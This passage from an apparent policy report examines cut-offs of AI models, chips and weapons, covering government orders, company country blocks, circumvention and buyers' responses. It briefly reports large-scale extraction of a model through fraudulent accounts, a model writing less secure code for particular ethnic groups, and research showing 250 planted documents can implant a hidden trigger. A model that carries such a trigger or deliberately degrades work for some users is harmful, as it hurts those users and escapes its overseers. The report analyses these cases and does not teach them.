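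The episode may also have reduced foreign trust in American companies. RANE, a risk consultancy, warned in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that such limits could help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. No published sales figures are yet available to test this forecast.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On the day Lutnick partly relented, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had planned a general launch, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. RANE reports that OpenAI said it did not want this kind of vetting to become permanent. The administration cleared a broad launch 12 days later, on 8 July, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a think tank that strongly opposes the administration.

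This limit hurt customers less than the Fable order because it came before GPT-5.6 launched, when nobody had built anything on the model that could stop working.

Both episodes followed an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June. It directed agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any power to require licences. Agencies also had 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency makes the final decision on which models are covered, according to Mondaq.

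The administration finished the framework at the start of August and has not published it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either. During the review, developers limit their own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses it. Foreign governments did not know whether they could qualify for early access. In early November, the White House's cyber office declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

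Kessler told Congress that any company thinking of avoiding the voluntary process now knows that BIS can restrict who gets its models, according to S&P Global. After June, a developer that declines to take part has to consider the risk of another Friday letter. Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, calls the result a licensing system in all but name. He accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of any role for Congress or the courts.

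The framework leaves out open-weight models, and officials wrote that nothing in it restricts them after release. Yet review before release matters most for open models, because the government could do little about them afterward, whereas it has already shown that it can recall a closed model. The strongest open models are Chinese, and their developers are very unlikely to submit them to the National Security Agency. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source as saying "China doesn't care about that", referring to the U.S. government's good graces. Isaac Harris, who runs a nonprofit focused on AI and national security, told Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters that it was still unclear how Washington would treat equally dangerous Chinese models in the American market.

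### Limits that companies imposed themselves

OpenAI never officially offered its models in China, but Chinese developers used them through servers in other countries. In late June 2024, OpenAI emailed some of these developers to say that from 9 July it would block traffic from places it did not support. It gave no detailed reason, though a month earlier it had described shutting down covert influence campaigns from China, Russia and elsewhere.

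Within days, Chinese competitors Baidu, Alibaba and the start-up Zhipu were offering cheap or free usage, and help with moving, to developers who switched to their models. Some Chinese businesses could also keep using OpenAI's models through Microsoft, which sold them under its own contracts. The block probably helped Chinese model companies more than it hurt Chinese developers, who had two weeks' notice and several substitutes.

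Anthropic, which already excluded users in China, went further in September 2025. It barred any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by Chinese companies or investors, wherever it operated. A Chinese technology group's subsidiary in Singapore, for example, could no longer sign up. BIS had applied similar restrictions to chip exports since 2023. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data with the intelligence services, and that they could use Claude's answers to train competing models. An executive told the *Financial Times* that the rule would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Zhipu again offered free usage to customers who switched.

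Microsoft's two best-known cut-offs in 2025 involved ordinary cloud services as much as AI. One affected Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner 49 percent owned by Russia's state oil company Rosneft. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July, and four days later its staff lost their Microsoft email and Teams accounts, even though Microsoft is American and India had imposed no sanctions. Nayara moved its email to Rediff, an Indian provider, and sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the service about eight days after the cut-off.

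In the other case, the *Guardian* and two Israeli publications reported on 6 August 2025 that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, had been storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands. In response, Microsoft hired lawyers to investigate. On 25 September it disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services, because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft said it had not read the customer's files and had relied on its own business records, such as how much storage the unit used in the Netherlands.

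By then the unit had already moved the recordings. The *Guardian* reported that up to 8,000 terabytes left the country within days of the first article and that the unit planned to store them on Amazon's cloud. Seven weeks was plenty of time for a customer with money and another willing supplier to move its data. Nayara didn't have that time and briefly lost access to its own correspondence, a risk specific to cloud services that hold the customer's data.

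| Cut-off | Trigger | Warning | How long it lasted | What users turned to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, China, 2024 | Use from an unsupported country | About two weeks | No end date | Chinese models; OpenAI's models through Microsoft |
| Microsoft, Nayara, 2025 | EU sanctions | None reported | About eight days | An Indian email provider |
| Anthropic, Chinese-owned firms, 2025 | Fear of spying and copying | Little or none | No end date | Chinese models |
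| Microsoft, Unit 8200, 2025 | Press reports of mass surveillance | Seven weeks after the reports | No end date | Reportedly Amazon |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | A way round the safeguards | About 90 minutes, to Anthropic | 18 days; longer for some Mythos users | Older Claude models and competitors |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Government request | Before launch | 12 days | Earlier models |

### How users get round a block

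The simplest way around a country block is to appear to be somewhere else, by routing traffic through another country or paying a reseller who has a foreign account. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, in *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024), measured how well such blocks had kept scientists from using ChatGPT. Its early versions overused certain words, such as "delve", so the researchers trained a program to detect its style in the abstracts of scientific papers. They estimated that by August 2023 scientists had used ChatGPT on about 12.6 percent of new preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. Use was 7.7 percent higher in countries where OpenAI did not allow access, chiefly China, than in countries where it did.

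Scientists in China have more reason than Americans to want help with English, so the difference might have been much larger without the block. The result shows that many people got around the block, but the block may still have had some effect. A company sending millions of requests would also find it harder to stay unnoticed than a scientist who visits a chat page once to polish an abstract.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, or 22 a day if spread over a month, which is similar to a busy programmer's usage. Anthropic said that one network of resellers had run more than 20,000 such accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic released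 a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

These figures come from Anthropic, the accuser, and count only what it detected. They also show that the supplier can catch some of this activity because it sees the requests, whereas a chipmaker gets no comparable record from a smuggled chip.

Copying is cheap compared with training a leading model from scratch. If each of the 16 million answers ran to 1,000 tokens (fragments of words), all 16 billion tokens would cost about $240,000 at $15 per million, a typical price for Claude at the time. Longer answers could cost several times more, but that would still be a small sum for a developer.

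How much a developer gains by copying another model depends on what it copies and which model it starts with. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained weaker open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first thought the results were about as good as ChatGPT, but tests showed that the models had mostly learned its confident style and were little better than before at facts, coding or mathematics. Two years later, in *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open model from Alibaba on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from a Google model, which took 26 minutes on 16 H100 GPUs. The resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview by up to 27 percent on competition mathematics. Alibaba's model was already good at mathematics, so the examples probably brought out ability that it largely had.

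Copying is the most damaging form of evasion for a supplier because closing the account doesn't undo it. Whatever the copier's model has learned stays in its weights, and if the copier publishes them, anyone can download them. Moonshot, one of the three accused developers, makes the Kimi model that matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's own test.

Suppliers have responded by demanding more proof of identity and by hiding a model's detailed reasoning, which is the most useful part to copy. Since 2025 OpenAI has asked some business customers for a government identity document before using its most advanced models. The check makes it much harder to set up 20,000 fake accounts, but a reseller can still pass it with one real person per account, and honest customers in poorer countries may struggle to meet it.

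Many users who are cut off don't need to evade the restriction, because they can switch to an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw. The drawback is mostly lower quality. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait, a senior official at Britain's AI Security Institute, said in June 2026 that open models might be only five to seven months behind the leading systems. On that estimate, a customer who lost the best closed model in June could have replaced it with one about as good as the best closed model of the previous winter. That would be a small loss for someone drafting letters, but a much larger one for a bank looking for holes in its network, since attackers may be using the newer model.

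## How do buyers respond to the risk of being cut off?

A company that loses access to one AI model can often switch to another the same afternoon, but replacing a country's military jets or chips takes much longer. Governments therefore have to decide years ahead how far to rely on a foreign supplier. Since 2025, many have said they worry about depending on American suppliers, but far fewer have cancelled anything.

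### When switching pays

Suppose a foreign system is worth 100 to a buyer over its lifetime and a home-made one is worth 70. A cut-off would cost the buyer 150, which is more than the system's whole value because it would probably come in a crisis, with no time to find a replacement. If *p* is the chance of a cut-off at some point in the system's life, the foreign system is worth

100 − 150*p*.

This drops below 70 when *p* is more than 30 ÷ 150, or 20 percent, so a buyer who thinks the chance is higher than that should switch.

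The total risk of being cut off grows with the time a buyer expects to use a system. A fighter jet may serve for 30 years, and over that time a risk of only 0.7 percent a year adds up to about 20 percent. For an AI chip replaced after five years, the risk would have to be about 4.4 percent a year to reach the same total. A government could therefore sensibly buy another country's chips but refuse its jets.

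In this example, the buyer initially estimates a 10 percent chance of being cut off. The table compares a control the supplier has announced, a rumoured control, and a cut-off of another buyer.

| Event | What the buyer now believes | Value of the foreign system | Chance above which the buyer switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% chance, cost 150 | 85 | 20% |
| Supplier announces a control that works at once | 10% chance, cost 250 | 75 | 12% |
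| Rumour of such a control, which the buyer thinks 25% likely to be true | 10% chance, average cost 175 | 82.5 | 17% |
| Supplier cuts off another customer | 25% chance, cost 150 | 62.5 | 20% |

Only the cut-off makes this buyer switch, because it changes the buyer's estimate of what the supplier is willing to do. The announced control makes the foreign system less valuable because it takes away the months that a stock of spare parts would provide. But a supplier that announces a control can also promise to use it only on stated grounds, while a rumour comes with no such promise. If the buyer believed the promise and halved its estimate of the chance of a cut-off to 5 percent, the foreign system would be worth 87.5, slightly more than with no control.

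Buyers can also split their purchases between foreign and home-made systems. Suppose the mixture is worth 85 and a cut-off would reduce that value by only 50, because the first few working jets or chips matter most. The mixture is then better than buying only foreign systems if the chance of a cut-off is above 15 percent, and better than buying only home-made ones if it is below 30 percent. Governments often behave as if the risk were in that range.

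If the home-made system improves from 70 to 85, it becomes the better choice at a 10 percent chance of a cut-off. An embargo that frightens a buyer into funding its own industry can therefore make the next embargo less effective.

### Turkey's industry after its embargoes

Turkey is the best case for studying how buyers respond to being cut off, because several suppliers have done this to it over half a century. In 1975, the year of the American embargo, the Turkish army's foundation set up the electronics company Aselsan to make military radios. Ten years later the government created an office to build up the defence industry, and Turkish workers began assembling F-16s under licence. The embargo made this effort more urgent but did not start it, since Turkey had founded its main aircraft company in 1973.

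The results took decades. By official figures, Turkey exported about $250 million of defence and aerospace goods in 2002 and about $7.1 billion in 2024. The United States' refusal to sell Turkey armed drones also helped, because it led Turkey to develop the TB2 drone, which it has since sold to more than 30 countries.

Much of this equipment still contained foreign parts, such as engines, which foreign governments could withhold as they had once withheld whole weapons. Turkey designed its Altay tank around a German engine and gearbox, but Germany withheld both, and Turkey had to redesign the tank around South Korean ones. The army received its first Altays in October 2025, years late. Pakistan agreed in 2018 to buy 30 Turkish attack helicopters, reportedly for $1.5 billion, but the United States refused to license the export of their engines, and Pakistan eventually turned to China.

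Turkish firms quickly replaced the Canadian drone camera, but they have not yet replaced the American engine in the Kaan fighter. After 50 years of building an alternative to foreign suppliers, Turkey has chosen to combine domestic and imported weapons. It has ordered Eurofighters and is trying again to rejoin the F-35 programme.

### Who has actually left the F-35?

Turkey's suppliers left it little choice, whereas the governments that have reconsidered the F-35 since 2025 are responding to the possibility of being cut off. Their worry is reasonable whether or not the jet has a kill switch, because it depends on the United States for data, parts and software. Governments' public statements about this risk differ from their decisions on contracts.

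| Country | Position at the start of 2025 | Announcement since | Effect on contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Agreement to buy 88 | Review, from March 2025 | Committed to at least 16; the rest undecided |
| Switzerland | Agreement to buy 36 | Fewer jets, to stay within budget | Smaller purchase, no cancellation |
| Spain | No order | Ruled out the F-35 in August 2025 | None to cancel |
| Portugal | No order | Minister expressed doubts in March 2025 | None to cancel |
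| Denmark | 27 ordered | 16 more, October 2025 | Larger purchase |
| Belgium | 34 ordered | 11 more, July 2025 | Larger purchase planned |
| Britain | 48 ordered | 12 more, June 2025 | Larger purchase planned |

Canada's case is the most important because Canada could still drop most of a large order. Prime Minister Mark Carney ordered the review on 14 March 2025, while the kill-switch rumour was spreading and Canada was in a trade war with the United States. *Canada Signed an Agreement to Buy 88 Lockheed Martin F-35A Fighter Jets* (Buckby, 2026) reports that the government expected to finish the review in 2025 but has set no deadline. Stephen Fuhr, the minister responsible for defence procurement and a former fighter pilot, has called the jet unaffordable.

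Canada received its first two F-35s at a base in Arizona in October 2026. paNOW's *Canada still reviewing F-35 purchase after RCAF received its first jets* (2026) reports that days later the defence minister, David McGuinty, said the government would take all the time it needed to weigh factors including industrial benefits and new pilotless aircraft. Ottawa has also ordered spare parts. The government's stated reasons for the review are about money and jobs, with little about being cut off. Leaving the order undecided is also useful in a trade dispute, which may be one reason the review has lasted so long.

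Sweden's Saab has offered to assemble its Gripen E fighter in Canada if Ottawa buys at least 40, and estimates of the jobs involved have risen from 6,000 to as many as 10,000 (Buckby (2026), in *Sorry, F-35*). Saab has named the Canadian companies that would help build the jet if the government chooses it (Pugliese (2026), in *If Canada picks the Gripen fighter, these local firms would help Saab*). A mixed fleet would reduce Canada's dependence on American software and mission data. It would reduce dependence on American engines less, because the American company GE makes the Gripen E's engine and Washington controls its export. Saab's supporters point to a plan to overhaul those engines in Ontario, which would help with repairs but not with new parts.

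Switzerland's dispute with the United States was over price. The Swiss government believed it had agreed a fixed price, but in 2025 the United States said the price was not fixed and the jets could cost up to 1.3 billion francs more. Swiss voters had narrowly approved a budget of 6 billion francs. In December 2025 the government decided to buy as many jets as that budget allowed, which meant fewer than 36.

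In August 2025 Spain's defence ministry ruled out the F-35, saying it would choose between the Eurofighter and a planned European jet. Spain had not signed a contract for the F-35, and it had promised to spend most of its new defence money in Europe. But its navy flies Harrier jump jets from a ship that most fighters cannot use, and the decision meant giving up the only Western replacement in production, the F-35B.

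Denmark is the most surprising of the countries that stayed with the F-35. President Trump had repeatedly said he wanted to take over Greenland, a Danish territory, and one prominent Danish legislator publicly regretted choosing the jet. Denmark nevertheless decided to add 16 F-35s to its 27. It had already paid for pilots, hangars and training, and would have had to pay for much of that again if it bought a second type of fighter. The F-35 is also harder for radar to detect than any other fighter a European country could buy soon.

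None of the seven countries has cancelled a signed contract outright. Doubts about American reliability have mostly influenced governments that had not yet committed. This fits the calculation, because leaving costs much more after the jets arrive.

### The H20 summons

China's government, unlike Denmark's, accused a supplier of hiding something in its product. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a slower chip designed for the Chinese market. The announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and said American experts had described Nvidia's location and remote shutdown technology as mature.

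Members of Congress had indeed introduced the Chip Security Act that May, and a week before the summons the White House's AI Action Plan had recommended exploring location verification. Neither the bill nor the plan proposed a shutdown feature. On 21 July China's Ministry of State Security had also warned that manufacturers might control foreign chips remotely, and recommended Chinese chips and operating systems for people in sensitive posts.

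Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. In a longer statement that followed, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company argued that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the government access put users off.

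Nvidia accepted software that reports on a chip's condition if the customer knows and agrees. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that a ping that checks location needs neither a kill switch nor a backdoor. Nvidia seems to treat location checks as the same commercial problem as kill switches and backdoors, because overseas customers may not care about the difference. Nvidia's denial that its chips had kill switches or backdoors covered only what they contained in 2025, and a firmware update could in principle add a control later.

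The summons itself carried little punishment. Under the laws the regulator cited, a company could be fined up to 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. A full cybersecurity review would have been much worse. The American memory maker Micron failed one in May 2023, seven weeks after it began, and operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying its products. The regulator did not open such a review of the H20 at the time of the summons, and it has not published evidence of a backdoor. China still quietly blocked H20 sales in the same year as the summons, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said its share of the Chinese market for AI chips had fallen to zero.

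### Beijing's mixed signals on the H200

When the United States approved sales of the much faster H200, Chinese companies ordered more than two million at about $27,000 each, according to Tech Newsday's *Chinese customs blocks Nvidia’s H200 imports, sources say*. That was nearly three times as many as Nvidia had in stock, though the Chinese government was less keen on the purchases.

In mid-January 2026, Chinese officials told customs agents to block Nvidia's H200 chips, though it was unclear whether the order was temporary, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese customs told to block H200 imports, report claims*. Beijing had also told organisations to use H200s only in special cases, such as university research, according to heise online's *USA allow export, but China does not let second-rate AI chips in*. Two weeks after the customs order, Beijing approved imports of more than 400,000 H200s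 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, three of China's largest technology companies, according to Edwards (2026), *China approves import of high-end Nvidia AI chips*.

Nvidia's H200 shipments to China remained small despite approvals. In July, Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress that shipments so far were "trivial" (Quaggin (2026), *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

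In early November, two people familiar with the matter said that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large imports (AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026)). Those chips would be worth about $16 billion, but Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China in the latest quarter. Either Nvidia has not yet counted most of the chips as sold or the sources overstated the number. Nvidia announced its halt in shipments later that month.

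### Distrust or industrial policy?

Liu reports in *China Plans to Let Top AI Firms Buy Limited Amount of Nvidia* that officials had held back purchases of Nvidia chips to protect Chinese chipmakers, then planned limited approvals to ease a shortage. If Beijing had mainly feared hidden switches, it would have kept the chips away from its most important companies and let less important users have them. Its January instruction about university research fits that motive, but approving 400,000 chips for the companies that run much of China's internet does not.

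Beijing has also discussed making companies buy a quota of Chinese chips before they may import foreign ones, according to a Reuters report reposted by LexisNexis. A quota would guarantee customers for Huawei but would not remove a backdoor from the imported chips. Companies that build chip factories in China must now buy at least half their equipment from Chinese suppliers, whether or not anyone suspects the foreign machines. The Decoder reports that the long-term goal is 100 percent.

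China also preferred its own chips before the dispute with the United States. Its government set up a large national fund for the chip industry in 2014, eight years before the United States restricted AI chip exports. Without American controls, it would probably still favour Chinese suppliers, though perhaps with less urgency and more imports.

American cut-offs have made the risk more urgent for Chinese buyers. In April 2018 the United States barred its companies from selling parts to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, and within weeks ZTE had stopped its main operations. Huawei began losing access to many American parts in 2019. Washington blocked H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. A buyer who has watched this happen could put the chance of a cut-off above 20 percent, the figure calculated above, even if the chips have no backdoor. In *Chinese Acquisition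 of AI Technology*, testimony to the commission that advises Congress on China, Lohn (2026) thinks that Chinese leaders may fear a cut-off during a crisis, and that they have accepted shortages to promote domestic chips.

Fear of a cut-off and a wish to support Huawei lead to the same purchases, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributes. Bargaining may also play a part. In January some sources could not say whether Beijing wanted to help its chipmakers or to gain leverage in talks with Washington (TradingPedia (2026)). The backdoor claim seems to have mattered least. It gave officials a public reason for a policy they had other reasons to pursue, and Nvidia would probably have sold few extra H20s even with better proof that the chips had no backdoor.

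Chinese companies, meanwhile, have shown little distrust. They ordered the chips, rented others abroad and, in some cases, allegedly smuggled them. A company that expects to replace a chip in five years can ignore a risk that its government has to consider because it plans for decades.

### Europe's plans after the Fable order

The June 2026 order against Anthropic gave foreign users of American models a reason to make the same calculation, and for most of them it favoured staying. If Fable 5 was worth 100 a year to a customer and the next-best model 90, the customer lost 10 × 18 ÷ 365, or about 0.5, by using the weaker model for eighteen days. Leaving for good would lose the customer 10 a year, so one such interruption a year would come nowhere near justifying it. Keeping an account with a second supplier would make sense, since it costs almost nothing. The calculation would be quite different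 for a bank that used Mythos 5 to defend its network.

This may explain why the foreign reaction was stronger in speeches than in sales figures, though governments have to consider cut-offs longer than 18 days. Europe already planned to build its own computing capacity. In 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund to help pay for AI "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. By August 2026 the plan had grown to €30 billion, but *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) described it as mostly unfunded.

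If Europe builds the gigafactories, they will probably run largely on American chips. Mistral, the leading French AI developer, planned its own data centre in 2025 around 18,000 Nvidia processors. Having the chips in Europe would still provide useful independence. The American government could cut off a European customer's access to Claude in about 90 minutes, but a chip that needs no operating licence keeps working through an embargo. Europe would lose access to the next generation of chips, though it would have time to respond.

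Some European institutions have switched suppliers, mostly for ordinary office software. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein moved more than 40,000 mailboxes off Microsoft's email system in 2025. The International Criminal Court decided that year to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package, after the United States sanctioned its prosecutor and he lost access to his Microsoft email. Microsoft said it had never suspended services to the court itself.

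### American companies on Chinese models

In the United States, the worry is about dependence on China. Major American companies use Chinese open-weight models partly because they can run them on their own servers, without sending sensitive data to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, according to Lohn. Airbnb has said it relies heavily on an Alibaba model. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees called such use a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years, The Record reported.

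A Chinese developer cannot cut these companies off, because the companies hold the model's weights. The remaining dangers are in the model itself. Lohn cites a report by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek's model wrote less secure code when told it was working for Tibetans or Uighurs. Lohn also cites research in which 250 planted documents were enough to give a model a hidden trigger. A company can test for such behaviour but may not find it.

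An American company using a Chinese model would most likely be cut off by the US government. The two chairs recommended barring such models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. If that happened, a contractor that had built its product on one would have to replace it, whatever the Chinese developer did.

### What has reassured buyers?

Suppliers can reassure buyers in several ways. Inspection reduces the fear of a hidden off switch, contract terms are meant to make a cut-off less likely, and software that buyers run themselves reduces the harm a cut-off would do.

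Britain's inspection of Huawei equipment is the longest public trial of this approach. From 2010 Huawei paid for a centre in Oxfordshire where security-cleared staff, overseen by British intelligence, examined its equipment and source code. The centre's oversight board reported in 2019 that it could give only limited assurance, because Huawei's engineering was poor. Britain's cyber security agency did not blame the defects on the Chinese state. For years the inspectors also struggled to show that the code they had read was the code running in the equipment. Anyone inspecting a chip's design would face the same problem.

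Inspection kept Huawei in the British market for a decade. But in May 2020 the United States, a third country, restricted Huawei's supply of chips. Two months later Britain banned Huawei's equipment from its 5G networks because the inspectors could no longer vouch for products made with replacement parts.

Microsoft got a similar result in China. It began letting the Chinese government examine Windows source code in 2003, and in 2017 it announced a special version of Windows 10 for Chinese officials. In 2019 Beijing reportedly ordered government offices to replace foreign computers and software within three years. Letting officials inspect the code may have won Microsoft some years of sales, but it couldn't overcome a policy of buying Chinese products.

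Contract terms are easy to offer, but buyers have reason to doubt them. The standard terms of American government arms sales let the United States cancel or suspend deliveries when its national interest requires, in unusual and compelling circumstances. In April 2025 Microsoft promised European governments that it would fight in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, but it could not promise to win. Less than two months later a French senator asked the company's legal director in France to guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without French consent, and he said under oath that he could not.

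Giving the buyer control of encryption keys or software goes further. A customer that holds the only key can stop a cloud company from reading its data, but not from shutting off its servers. Protection against a shutdown requires someone local to run the service. Amazon opened a separate European cloud in Germany in January 2026, with staff who live in the EU, and two French ventures run Microsoft's and Google's software in their own data centres. These services would probably keep running for a while after a sudden order from Washington, but they need American updates, as the F-35 does. None has yet been tested by a real cut-off. Among F-35 buyers, only Israel is known to have obtained similar control.

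The United States once tried removing a control altogether. Until May 2000, it deliberately made the civilian signal of GPS, its satellite navigation system, less accurate. In 2007 it announced that its next generation of satellites would not have this feature. Europe kept building its own system, Galileo, and agreed that same year to pay for it with public money. Europeans had several other reasons to want Galileo, and American officials could still have jammed or withheld the GPS signal in other ways. The announcement also came seven years after the United States stopped degrading the signal, when work on Galileo was already under way.

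Nobody has tried sharing the power to license chips among several signatories. The closest working example is the key that protects the internet's address system. Since 2010 volunteers from many countries have helped guard it, and three of the seven at a site must take part before anyone can use it. The arrangement has worked well, though in February 2020 a faulty lock on a safe delayed a signing ceremony for several days. In 2022 ICANN, the organisation in charge, refused Ukraine's request to revoke Russia's internet domains. This showed some independence for a Californian non-profit, but no government had ordered it to comply.

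SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment instructions, is a less encouraging example. Thousands of banks own it and central banks from several countries oversee it, but it is based in Belgium, and it disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 and Russian banks in 2022 because EU law required it to. China had opened its own payment system by 2022 and has been expanding it since.
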